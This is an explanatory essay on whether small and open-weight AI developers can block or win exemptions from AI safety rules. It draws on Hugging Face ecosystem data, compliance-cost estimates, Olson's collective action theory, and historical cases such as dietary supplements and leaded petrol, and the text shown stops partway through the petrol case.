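# Can many small and open-source AI developers block safety regulation?

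## Small developers, open weights and the cost of a safety rule

Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to write safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI). A typical rule requires developers to test their AI models for dangerous abilities, publish a plan for dealing with them, and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Legislators mostly have a few large laboratories in mind, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but depending on how a law is drafted, it can also cover start-ups, university groups, non-profits and hobbyists who share models. Some of these smaller developers, together with companies and associations that claim to speak for them, have fought such rules in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington. Whether such a scattered group can block a costly rule, or at least win an exemption, depends first on who its members are and what the rule would require of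 them.

An AI model is a file of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a computer runs a large body of text or images through the model and adjusts the weights until the output is good. Some companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Much of what small developers do starts from open-weight models.

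### Who does what

The best place to find these developers is the Hugging Face Hub, a website that hosts models and datasets for download. Hugging Face (2026) reported that the Hub had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. Very few organisations provide this kind of hosting, and the other large one is GitHub, where programmers store code.

Training a model from scratch is the expensive activity, and few organisations do it at the top end. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, names six leading developers: Meta, Alibaba's Qwen team, Mistral AI, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft. None of the six is small. Some smaller organisations also train from scratch, such as the American non-profit Ai2, but they can't be counted reliably from the Hub's records, because a model's page shows which model it was built from only if the uploader tagged it.

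Modifiers, who adapt a model that someone else released, are easier to find. They may fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller body of data), quantize it (store the weights at lower precision so that they fit on a cheaper machine) or attach an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes its style or skill). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped how 1.86 million models derive from one another. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. The Qwen family is about a thousand times larger, with 151,448 derivatives and roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. These figures count repositories, and one person may own hundreds.

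Download figures suggest that individuals have caught up with companies. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, split the Hub's downloads by type of developer:

| Type of developer | Share of downloads, 2022 and earlier | Share of downloads, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Volunteer communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |
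| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 5.4% |

These shares are a poor measure of independence from the large laboratories. Three accounts that mainly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. As Longpre and colleagues point out, such a download can be credited to either the repackager or the maker of the base model, and the choice changes who looks important.

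Most of these models are hardly used. Hugging Face reports that about half have fewer than 200 downloads and that the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. The second figure of 200 appears to be a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues, whose data the company uses, attribute the same 49.6% to the 2,875 models that reached the weekly top 200 at some point in five years. Even 2,875 is a small fraction of nearly 2 million models, so a rule that applied only above some level of use would exempt almost all of them.

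Other firms and programmers build products on a model without changing it. The only figure to hand is rough. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Stanford's AI Index for over 5 million AI-related projects on GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020, though many of those must be abandoned or trivial. The line between building on a model and modifying it is also blurry. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) excludes firms that use a model as it is, but counts "scaffolding" as modification. Scaffolding is software around the model that lets it, for instance, use tools, and many start-ups build it.

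Hobbyists overlap with the modifiers. They run models at home, make adapters for artistic styles and convert files for others to use. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a second-hand summary of Hugging Face's mid-year analysis, reports that Qwen published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models into GGUF, a popular format for home computers. Hobbyists' hardware is modest. Longpre and colleagues put the median downloaded model in 2025 at 406 million parameters, which an ordinary laptop can run, though a few very large models raised the mean to about 20 billion.

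### Open-weight and open source

People often call all of these models "open source", but most are not. Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it. For AI, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, also asks for the code and detailed information about the training data, arguing that weights alone don't let anyone study how the developer made the model. Half of the ten most-used open models in a Mozilla survey have a licence approved by the Initiative, which notes that this does not make them open source AI.

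Ai2 (2026) publishes its training data along with its weights, so it meets the stricter definition of open source. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 and earlier to just under 40% in 2025. A legislator who exempts "open source" from a rule may mean the looser definition, which covers most of the Hub, or the stricter one, which covers a shrinking part of it.

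### What a developer gives up on release

When a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, every request passes through its machines, so it can log or refuse the request, close the user's account, or swap in a corrected model overnight. It loses these controls when it publishes the weights, because users can download the file and run it on their own hardware without sending anything back. If the developer later removes the file from the Hub, existing copies remain, and anyone who has one can upload it again.

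*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that a release cannot be undone and that a developer who issues a patch cannot make anyone install it. Malicious users have every reason not to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer cannot watch for abuse or trace a given misuse to its source. This admission carries some weight because the Chinese company Z.AI, which releases open models itself, co-wrote the framework.

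Built-in safeguards offer limited protection. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about chemical weapons, but a modifier can train the refusal away. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on even harmless datasets accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. Developers have started to use tamper-resistant training methods and to filter dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI reported that deliberately corrupted versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models stayed below its threshold for high capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that result but says it is still uncertain how well such safeguards work against real attacks.

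The dispute is about whether the benefits of openness are worth these losses. The argument for release is that it spreads access and scrutiny: outsiders can audit a model for flaws its maker missed or concealed, researchers can study its inner workings, a hospital can run it without sending patient records abroad, and a few firms don't get to decide what everyone may build. The argument against is that nobody can withdraw or supervise a model once it is out, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse as an international problem for that reason. Much depends on how capable the model is. Seger and colleagues accepted that open release had done more good than harm so far, but argued that some coming models would be too dangerous to release, at least at first. It also matters whether scrutiny leads to repairs. When a stranger finds a flaw in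 ordinary software, it usually gets a fix that most users install, but fixes for models are harder to make and easier to ignore. Tse and colleagues note one limit on the risk: running and fine-tuning the largest models takes serious computing power, so mostly well-funded attackers could misuse them. A hobbyist with a laptop has nowhere near that much computing power, so it is misleading to treat all small and open-source developers as one group.

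### The duties, and who could carry them

Safety laws draw on a fairly short list of duties, several of which appear in California's SB 53 of 2025. According to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*, a developer must review its safety plan every year, publish a report on each frontier model before release, and notify the state of a critical incident within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Other bills have set different thresholds or proposed other kinds of duties, so the question for each duty is who could perform it if it applied.

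| Duty | Who could perform it | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Laboratories that train large models; well-staffed modifiers, for the version they changed | Modifiers often know little about the original; hobbyists lack the expertise |
| Published safety plan | Any organisation with staff to write one and follow it | A hobbyist can copy a template, which protects nobody |
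| Incident reports | Product builders, who hear from users; developers who run their own service | A developer who only publishes weights seldom learns of an incident |
| Outside audit | Firms that can pay an auditor | Price, and a fresh audit for every modified version |
| Liability for harm | Firms with assets or insurance | An individual cannot pay a large judgment, and a court must first trace the harm to one version |
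| Control over later uses | Companies that keep their weights private; a host, for the copy on its own site | Nobody can reach a copy on someone else's machine |

The duty to control later uses of a model separates open-weight developers from other developers, whatever their size. Neither Meta nor a student can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a strict version of this duty amounts to a ban on publishing weights.

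Williams and colleagues think modifiers could reasonably test a changed model for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. But without information about the base model, a modifier may be unable to judge what the change did, and the original developer cannot foresee every change that strangers will make. Putting the duty on the original developer spares small modifiers, but it may push that developer to restrict modification, or leave the regulator with no one to act against when the original developer's precautions fail. Williams and colleagues favour rules on original developers plus voluntary guidance, with direct duties held in reserve for modifiers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. That order is sensible if few modifiers are dangerous, but nobody has shown whether that is true.

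Current practice suggests that even a light documentation rule, if it covered every developer, would put most models on the Hugging Face Hub in breach on its first day. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a model card, the Hub's standard description page, and that the median card was about 238 words long. An earlier study of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that 14% disclosed their training data and 32% a licence. No law required any of this, so the figures reflect developers' habits rather than their ability to comply.

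### A fixed cost on a small income

Much of the cost of a safety rule does not grow with the size of the firm. A safety plan needs a lawyer and an engineer whether the company has ten customers or ten million. Suppose a duty costs $300,000 a year. That is 30% of revenue for a firm that earns $1 million and 0.003% for one that earns $10 billion. The large firm may well spend more because it has more models and more to test, but it would have to spend ten thousand times as much to use the same share of its revenue.

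The $300,000 is an illustration, and real estimates have to come from neighbouring fields. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, reports California's official estimate for a risk assessment under its privacy rules. The state estimated that the assessment would take a business 120 hours in the first year and 18 to 36 hours a year after that. The first-year figure is 6% of the annual work of a founder who works alone for 2,000 hours a year, and 0.006% of that of a company of a thousand people. The essay treats the state's numbers as unreliable and gives estimates from three language models that were asked to play compliance officer. Two of them projected 400 to 580 hours for the first year, and the top of that range would take up 29% of the founder's year. These simulated estimates are weak evidence, though official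 estimates of this kind also have a poor reputation.

The state's own estimates are also highest in the first year. California expected businesses to spend $207 million on risk assessments in the first year and $31 million to $62 million a year after that, according to figures quoted in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.* A new company would face the higher first-year costs. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* again used language models to estimate the cost of a second bill, AB 1018, which dealt with automated decisions, and arrived at $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade. That would make the $300,000 a year plausible if the method were reliable and a rule on automated decisions cost about as much as a rule on dangerous capabilities, but neither assumption is safe.

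These percentages are zero for firms the rule exempts, which is why so much lobbying is about thresholds. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), SB 53 and its New York counterpart, the RAISE Act, are both designed not to apply to small developers.

The cost of a rule can't be measured as a share of revenue for hobbyists, because they have no revenue. If complying would cost them much, they can stop or ignore the rule, and ignoring it seems quite likely. Laufer and colleagues found that modified models tend to carry looser licences than the models they are based on, at times in breach of the original terms, so plenty of modifiers already disregard legal conditions that a large company wrote and could in principle enforce. A hobbyist who stands to lose a few weekends, or who expects never to comply, has much less reason to write to a legislator than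 a start-up facing a $300,000 bill, and people with so little at stake are notoriously hard to organise.

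## When many small producers can block a rule

The economist Mancur Olson gave the usual explanation of why such people don't organise. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it together, even if they are rational and agree completely about what they want. Most political scientists of his day took for granted that they would, much as one person acts on her own interest.

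A political victory is a collective good, so a group can't withhold it from members who did nothing to win it. If a bill fails, a developer who ignored it escapes its costs as fully as one who paid for a lobbyist. Olson compared this with a competitive market. Every firm wants a higher price, and the firms could raise it if they all produced less. But one firm's cutback is too small to affect the price, so each keeps producing and the price falls.

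### A campaign that nobody pays for

Suppose a safety rule would cost 10,000 developers $5,000 each, or $50 million in total, and a $2 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. The campaign would then save the developers an expected $5 million. If they split its cost evenly, each would pay $200 for an expected saving of $500.

A developer deciding whether to send her $200 would be contributing a ten-thousandth of the budget, which buys a ten-thousandth of the effect, or 0.001 percentage points. With $5,000 at stake, that is worth 5 cents to her. If the others pay, she gets nearly all of her $500 without contributing, and if they don't, her $200 achieves almost nothing. The other 9,999 developers face the same choice, so nobody pays.

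For a firm with $1 billion at stake, 10 percentage points are worth $100 million, so it pays the whole $2 million itself and the small developers benefit for free. Olson's general condition is that a member gains from paying the full cost if F × V > C, or F > C/V, where C is the cost of the campaign, V is the value of the result to the whole group, and F is one member's share of that value. Among the small developers, C/V is 0.4 and each one's F is 0.0001. Including the large firm raises V to $105 million and lowers C/V to about 0.02, while the firm's own F is about 0.95. In this example, anyone with more than $20 million at stake would pay alone.

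Olson argued that in a large group nobody notices one missing contribution, so a developer who holds back won't lead others to do the same. Fear of that reaction therefore gives her no good reason to contribute. In a group of only twenty start-ups, members would notice who had dropped out, and they might or might not bargain their way to a joint campaign. Olson thought his theory could not settle which would happen.

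The 5-cent figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that each dollar reduces the risk by the same amount. Real campaigns have start-up costs, so the first $200 probably achieves nothing. If a campaign has no effect until it raises the full $2 million, the developer who gives the last $200 secures the entire 10-point reduction, which is worth $500 to her, so she should contribute. But a developer deciding whether to give would have to see at least a 40% chance that hers was the deciding contribution, which is hard to believe in a group of 10,000. The second assumption is that developers care only about money, and many clearly don't.

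### Who pays anyway

Many large groups do have lobbyists. Sometimes one member gains enough to pay for lobbying alone, as the billion-dollar firm does. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". The member need not be a developer. Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, and investors with stakes in many start-ups are obvious candidates. A fund that owned 20% of each of 400 start-ups, each facing a $300,000 cost, would have $24 million at stake, which is above the $20 million threshold.

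Olson called this arrangement exploitation of the great by the small, because the large member pays nearly all the cost. The drawback for the small members is that the large member funds only as much lobbying as suits its own interest and, to extend Olson's argument, also decides what to ask for. If it can get a clause that solves its own problem but not theirs, it has no reason to hold out for more.

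An organisation can also attach private rewards or penalties to membership, which Olson called selective incentives. The American Medical Association helped its members defend themselves against malpractice suits and published a journal that 89% of doctors in a Michigan survey received. Many states required lawyers to join the bar association. A group that only lobbies has few such incentives to offer a hobbyist, who can download models whether or not she pays dues.

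In Olson's account, the biggest lobbies of his time overcame the problem by providing their members with other benefits, with lobbying as a by-product. One of his main cases is the Illinois Farm Bureau, whose political organisation owned all the voting stock in a set of insurance and supply companies. Some of the insurers dealt only with members, and the supply cooperatives generally paid dividends only to members, so for many farmers staying out cost more than the dues. In 1925 the Illinois organisation had a tenth fewer members than Iowa's, but by 1933 it had twice as many. Other states copied the scheme, and national membership rose from 163,000 in 1933 to 1,275,000 in 1947.

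Farmers joined the Farm Bureau to buy insurance, and their dues paid for its lobbying whether they agreed with it or not. Olson noticed that the Bureau seemed to grow very fast when its policies were least popular. Any association that claims to speak for thousands of AI developers may likewise not represent their views, since they may have joined for cheap computing or a conference ticket.

### Whether size is the problem

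Later writers accepted much of this but disputed the claim that large groups fail because they are large. In the 1980s, the sociologist Pamela Oliver argued that this claim fails under close technical analysis. The dispute centers on what economists call jointness of supply, which is high when extra people can share a benefit without leaving less for the others. A grant from a fixed pot has no jointness, because each new claimant shrinks everyone's share, whereas defeating a bill saves each developer the same $5,000 whether there are 100 others or 100,000.

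In the worked example, a dollar given to the campaign returns a fortieth of a cent to the donor, however many developers there are. With only 1,000 developers, each would owe $2,000 and get 50 cents back, which is just as bad a bargain. The obstacle is that each developer has so little at stake compared with the price of a campaign. A bigger group may even do better, because it is more likely to include someone rich or stubborn enough to start one.

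Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, found another case that favours large groups. In their model, if the burden of lobbying rises at least as fast as the square of the amount each person does, larger groups are more effective even when members must share the prize. Volunteer time works roughly like this. An hour spent writing to a legislator is easy to spare, but someone who spends 500 hours may lose her job. If the burden grows with the square of the hours, 10,000 people who give an hour each bear a total of 10,000 units, while one person who put in all 10,000 hours would bear 100 million. Money is different, because a large firm can hire a second lobbyist for about the price of the first. The advantage of numbers also shrinks if every volunteer has to spend a day reading the bill before she can say anything useful about it.

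Some experimental evidence also counts against Olson. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports laboratory experiments in which groups of up to 100 people provided a shared good as small groups do, even though one person's contribution hardly mattered. But those people had the choice put in front of them, whereas a bill could affect 10,000 developers who may never have heard of it. Real industries with many small producers, such as those that fought over dietary supplements, leaded petrol and software patents, are a better guide.

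### Acting from conviction

Olson admitted that his theory explains little about charities, religious groups and people devoted to a cause. This is a large gap, because the civil-rights and environmental movements built lasting organisations even though one supporter's effort could hardly change the result.

Open-source developers already give away work that anyone can use, but they may be less willing to join a movement against a bill. Writing code is interesting and builds a reputation, while opposing a bill is mostly tedious. In the example, a developer will send her $200 if she gets $199.95 worth of satisfaction from doing so. If 2% of the 10,000 care enough to pay, they raise $40,000, which might hire a lobbyist for a few months.

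Olson thought, however, that people stop weighing the burden of an act against its benefits once the burden falls below some threshold. He used this to explain why millions vote for a political party without ever giving it money. Signing an open letter or sending a form email takes about as little effort as voting, so a scattered group of developers should be able to produce thousands of signatures but very little money. If a campaign has thousands of signatures and substantial funding, it is worth finding out where the funding came from.

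Supporters of safety rules can also be motivated by conviction. Olson remarked that if people expect an incalculably large benefit from a cause, even a tiny share of it could justify contributing. He had utopias in mind, but someone who thinks AI could kill everyone is in much the same position.

### Where the costs and benefits fall

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by whether its costs and its benefits each fall on a few people or on many. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of the book in which he did this, describes the four kinds of politics that result. The examples in the table come from a Stanford GSB lecture slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

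| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing tax loopholes) |
| **Costs diffuse** | Client politics (river and harbour works) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

A safety rule that covers only the largest laboratories fits the entrepreneurial category. A handful of firms bear the cost, and the benefit goes to people who would otherwise be harmed by an accident or an attack, none of whom know they are the ones being protected. The laboratories would probably fight the bill, and it will need a determined legislator or campaign group behind it. Small developers have no direct financial reason to take part.

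A rule that covers everyone who releases a model doesn't quite fit the majoritarian box, where there is no organised opposition. Its costs seem diffuse too, but the large laboratories are still subject to it and still have lobbyists. If the rule leaves them worse off overall, they oppose it alongside 10,000 sympathetic small developers who also bear its costs. If it hurts their smaller competitors more than it hurts them, they may gain on balance, and the bill moves to the client box, where organised supporters face opponents who can't organise. Extending a rule to small developers could therefore make it easier or harder to pass.

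DeLong relays the objection that often nobody knows in advance how the costs and benefits in the scheme will fall. This is true of AI rules, since estimates of their cost to a small firm are little better than guesses. The political scientist Charles Cameron objects in a textbook chapter, *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, that politics itself determines who bears the cost. The revenue threshold in an AI bill, for instance, may move several times before the final vote. Cameron asks instead whether each side has an effective organisation, and by that measure business starts well ahead. Corporations made up 36% of the organised interests in a 2006 directory of Washington representatives and public-interest groups made up 4%, although the number of public-interest groups had more than doubled since 1981.

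### Money and message

Organised industries vary in what they can do politically. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, divides an industry's political power into four parts, which all matter because they bring a politician votes, either directly or through donations and publicity. Callander does not rate small developers, so the last column is a judgement based on the facts about them.

| Source of power | Meaning | Small AI developers |
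|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Votes in the industry and its supply chain | Moderate: millions of people use open models, but few have much at stake and many live abroad |
| Message | Public sympathy | Strong: founders, students and researchers make appealing witnesses |
| Money | Funds for donations and campaigns | Weak, unless a wealthy ally pays |
| Coverage | Votes in the places that decide elections | Uncertain: probably good around San Francisco and thin in most other districts |

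A large technology company has the opposite profile, with plenty of money but few voters who worry about its compliance costs. Money and voter support are more effective together than apart. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* cites the National Rifle Association as a precedent, because it joins a mass membership of gun owners to what is in effect a wealthy trade association of gun manufacturers. It has repeatedly defeated stronger background checks at gun shows, even though about 80% of both Democrats and Republicans favour them. Enthusiasm without organisation is much less effective. The Occupy movement of 2011 had many angry supporters but never agreed on a programme, and the chapter concludes that it accomplished nothing.

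Callander's main argument is that by the time policymakers know which AI rules are right, the industry may be strong enough to block them. Policymakers learn about harms mostly by watching people use the technology, but wider use also makes the industry larger and more politically powerful. Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry as a warning, since it became the largest political contributor of the 2024 American election cycle. That money came from the enormous market value of its biggest firms, so the example is weak evidence of what small holders or programmers could have done. A rule passed late would also do nothing about open-weight models already in circulation.

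### Ignoring a rule

Small developers also have power without lobbying, because thousands of them can ignore a rule after it becomes law. Suppose compliance costs each of 10,000 developers $5,000, and the regulator has the staff to inspect 50 of them a year. Each developer then has a 0.5% chance of being inspected, so the expected penalty from a $100,000 fine is $500. The fine would have to exceed $1 million to make compliance cheaper, and most small developers could never pay that. There is also no collective action problem, because a developer who ignores the rule saves $5,000 whatever the others do.

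This falls far short of blocking the rule. Large companies will mostly obey it, and so will start-ups that need investors or corporate customers. The regulator can also impose a duty on hosts such as Hugging Face and GitHub. It would then cover the most convenient copies of a model without having to find the model's makers.

There is little evidence on how far mass disobedience can go. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, the economist Bruce Yandle compares AI with the printing press. Elizabeth I tried to censor printing by assigning the right to print to a member of the printers' guild, and other countries regulated or outlawed presses, but Yandle says effective control of knowledge eventually became impossible. That took a long time, though, and a safety rule that held for even ten years might achieve most of what its sponsors hoped. Mass disobedience may matter more when legislators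 expect it, because they then have a reason to leave small developers out of the bill.

### Exemptions

Legislators often find it easier to exempt small developers than to fight them. A legislator who mainly wants to regulate a few large laboratories gives up little by exempting everyone else, provided that small developers' models really are less dangerous. The exemption also spares the regulator thousands of cases it couldn't handle, and protects it from ridicule. DeLong recounts that the American workplace-safety agency got into more trouble for requiring split toilet seats, and for a booklet warning farmers about slippery manure, than for any of its more important actions. Fining a student for not filing a safety plan would invite similar ridicule.

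Exemptions also divide the opposition. Callander suggests that regulation could separate the parts of the AI industry with the most money from the parts with many jobs and a message that the public likes. An exemption for small developers does roughly that. In the worked example, it cuts each small developer's stake from $5,000 to nothing. The large firm still has $1 billion at stake and will keep paying for its $2 million campaign, but the campaign may have less effect because the small developers' founders will no longer testify beside it. Even so, the campaign is worth the money as long as it cuts the chance of the rule by more than 0.2 percentage points.

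Some small developers have reasons to keep opposing the rule. A start-up that hopes to grow may worry about crossing the threshold, and a developer who modifies a large company's open-weight models will lose them if the rule leads the company to stop publishing them. Others may not trust how the rule is drafted. Theory doesn't establish how many would keep opposing it for these reasons.

Someone also has to lobby for the exemption, and since everyone in the exempt class benefits, there is a smaller free-rider problem within that class. The firm most likely to do the lobbying is one with a large stake in how the exemption is defined. An exemption for "open source" could free a company like Meta from a duty, while one for small developers would not. Olson added that an association can lobby for exceptions for particular members, which it can offer as a private reward to those who pay.

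Small developers may not be responsible for an exemption they receive. The sponsor may never have meant to regulate them and may have added the clause only to make that explicit. Better evidence of their influence would be an earlier draft that did regulate them, along with some sign that their objections led to the change.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Large firms don't always oppose regulation, and some critics of AI safety rules explain this with Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory. It is named after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists on moral grounds and bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competition for a day. Yandle holds that regulation with both kinds of supporter is especially durable.

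Yandle applies this to AI in his Reason essay. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license AI systems, and Microsoft and Google soon called for regulation as well. Yandle suspects that such rules would protect firms that already had a lead. He allows that Altman may have been sincere, and bases his case for self-interest on OpenAI standing to gain.

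The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance to AI safety laws, explains that compliance costs weigh most heavily on small firms and newcomers, so a large firm can gain an advantage over them even if it spends more in total. The large firm is also already organised to lobby, while the founders of companies that don't yet exist are not. And it has a motive, because quality-adjusted prices for generative models have fallen by about 80% since 2023 and the technical lead keeps changing hands. Callander describes a related tactic, in which early entrants lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach.

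All this shows that large firms could gain from a rule that burdens small ones, but not that they support rules for that reason. They might be worried about the technology, or they might expect something harsher if they refuse to cooperate, a motive R Street Institute itself mentions. We can tell these motives apart by watching how firms respond to exemptions for small developers. A firm that wants to burden small rivals should oppose exempting them and lose interest in the bill once they are exempt. A firm that fears a harsher law should back a mild one with or without the exemption, and its support should fade when the threat does. A firm worried about catastrophe should accept duties that fall only on itself, at least if it thinks small developers' models are less dangerous.

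Researchers could check much of this in successive drafts and lobbying letters, though internal documents would be better evidence. Once a law is in force, they could also check whether fewer new firms enter the market and whether prices fall more slowly. California's SB 53 already seems to fit the theory poorly because it has a high revenue threshold. If the law protects the largest laboratories from any competitors, those competitors are companies about to cross the revenue threshold, which are not small.

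R Street Institute argues that the effect is the same whether or not anybody intended it. That makes the claim easier to check, since it depends on who pays under the text of a particular law rather than on anyone's motives. But the theory applies equally to opponents of regulation. A company that sells chips or computing power can profit from a rule's defeat while volunteers who believe in open software make the moral case against the rule, and neither Reason nor R Street Institute considers that coalition.

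## Dietary supplements, leaded petrol and software patents

A coalition of many small opponents defeated tighter regulation of dietary supplements in the United States in 1994. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had wanted more control, but manufacturers, health-food shops and their customers sent millions of letters, and Congress passed a law that weakened the agency. Small oil refiners who faced limits on lead in petrol in the 1970s and 1980s won only extra time to comply. European programmers fought a law on software patents, which failed in 2005, but by then the large companies that had supported it also wanted it to fail.

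### Supplements and the people who took them

The dispute over supplements began with a 1990 law that let the FDA regulate health claims on food labels. In 1992 Senator Orrin Hatch introduced a bill to stop the agency from making a supplement illegal because of a health claim. The bill failed, but according to WholeFoods Magazine's *Industry trailblazers and the fight for health freedom*, Hatch persuaded Congress to exempt supplements from the new labelling rules until the end of 1993. That gave the industry about a year to organise, while a committee set up by FDA commissioner David Kessler worked on how to regulate its products.

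Much of the campaign took place in shops. According to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *DSHEA*, health-food stores across the country held "blackout days", covering up products they said the FDA would take away, and offered customers petitions and postcards. The retail chain GNC did much of the organising. Horn, in *Greg Horn's business of nutrition*, describes how the company designed fold-out cardboard desks for shops and stocked them with form letters that customers only had to sign. It also sent the kits to independent shops, even though they saw GNC as a threat to their business, and checked that its own staff were asking every customer to write.

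Horn says GNC paid for about half of the industry's multimillion-dollar campaign, which produced about 2.5 million letters, or roughly 4,700 for each member of Congress. Horn took part in the campaign and is proud of it, so the letter count may be too high. But the encyclopedia entry *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act, 1994* reports a belief that members of Congress heard as much from constituents about this bill as about any other national legislation of the time.

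This is close to what Olson would have predicted, with GNC as the large member that pays and the small shops benefiting from their rival's money. Most customers gave only a signature, but a few gave far more. Rosemary Minervini, a dental hygienist from Kansas City, feared losing access to her supplements. WholeFoods Magazine's *DSHEA through a retailer's eyes* describes how she took three months off work and toured several states at her own expense to hold meetings in health-food shops.

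The U.S. Congress' *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994* became law that October. Its fourth section required the FDA to prove that a supplement was unsafe before acting against it. CRN's *Dietary Supplement Health & Education Act (DSHEA)*, a trade association's summary, adds that the FDA could no longer regulate supplement ingredients as food additives. The maker of a food additive has to show that it is safe before selling it, so the FDA lost one way of keeping an ingredient off the market. The act also included rules on labelling, but small producers still got much more than an exemption, because Congress rewrote the law in favour of their whole industry, including GNC.

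The number of manufacturers probably had little to do with this. Hatch was a determined sponsor from Utah, a state with many supplement companies. Natural Products Insider's *How Congress revolutionized supplement industry*, written by someone who volunteered in Hatch's office, gives him the credit. But Hatch had already failed with a related bill in 1992, before the shops' campaign of 1993 and 1994, so his support can't have been enough. The letters probably made the difference. The comparison is rough, because bills often need a second attempt anyway. Most of these accounts also come from people in the industry who have reason to think well of their own campaign.

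The number of shops may have mattered more than the number of manufacturers. Shops all over the country let the campaign find voters in many districts who already took supplements and could easily believe that the government was about to ban them. Someone who uploads a fine-tuned model seldom meets the people who use it. Hugging Face is better placed to reach those users, as GNC reached its customers.

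### Extra time for small refiners

Small oil refiners had no comparable following among motorists, but they had a good argument for special treatment. Adding lead was the cheap way to give petrol the high octane that car engines needed. A refinery that used less lead had to buy new equipment and use more crude oil to make the same amount of petrol, which was harder for a small plant. But lead is poisonous, and it harms young children most.

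In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in their petrol in stages. It exempted small refiners until 1977 because they needed longer to prepare. Congress then gave them a sliding scale that let the smallest refineries use the most lead. The limits below come from *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1983), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ended the special treatment.

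| Period | Large refiners (grams of lead per gallon) | Small refiners (grams of lead per gallon) |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's 1973 plan | 1.7 from 1975, falling to 0.5 by 1979 | No limit until 1977 |
| October 1980 to October 1982 | 0.5, after a postponement | From 2.65 for the smallest down to 0.80 |
| November 1982 to June 1983 | 1.10, counting leaded petrol only | Sliding scale, after the court struck down a limit of 1.90 |
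| From July 1983 | 1.10, counting leaded petrol only | 1.10, counting leaded petrol only |

The new limit of 1.10 grams allowed about as much lead in 1982 as the earlier limit of 0.5 grams. The earlier limit was an average over all the petrol a refiner made, while the new one applied only to leaded petrol, which was by then slightly less than half of the total. As leaded petrol went out of use, the old limit would have let refiners put more and more lead into each leaded gallon.

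In 1977 the House of Representatives voted to make the relief permanent, but the Senate agreed only to a grace period ending in October 1982, and the Senate's version became law. Senator Edmund Muskie said the grace period would give small refineries time to install equipment or make other plans.

Small refiners got another chance in February 1982, when the EPA asked whether to relax the lead standard for everyone or only for them. In August it proposed a permanent limit of 2.50 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol for refineries that made up to 10,000 barrels of petrol a day and did not belong to a large refiner. All 60 independent health professionals and all 32 state and local governments that commented on the February notice opposed any loosening, and all 25 governments that discussed a special limit for small refiners opposed it. In October the EPA dropped the proposal and gave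 small refiners until July 1983 to meet the same limit as everyone else.

The EPA had estimated that by 1990, with a special limit for small refiners, total lead in petrol would be 20.0 billion grams a year instead of 16.2 billion. The small refiners' share of it would rise from 9% to 34%, because cheaper production would let them take business from the large refiners. An exemption for small producers can therefore grow large if it gives them a big enough cost advantage. The EPA also thought it unfair that the greatest benefit would go to the few small refiners that had put off buying the equipment.

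The Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force, which represented 13 small refiners, went to court, and two other companies brought their own challenges. The Task Force's survey had covered 64 small refineries. Some refiners may have owned several of these, but most of those with something to gain seem to have left the expense to others.

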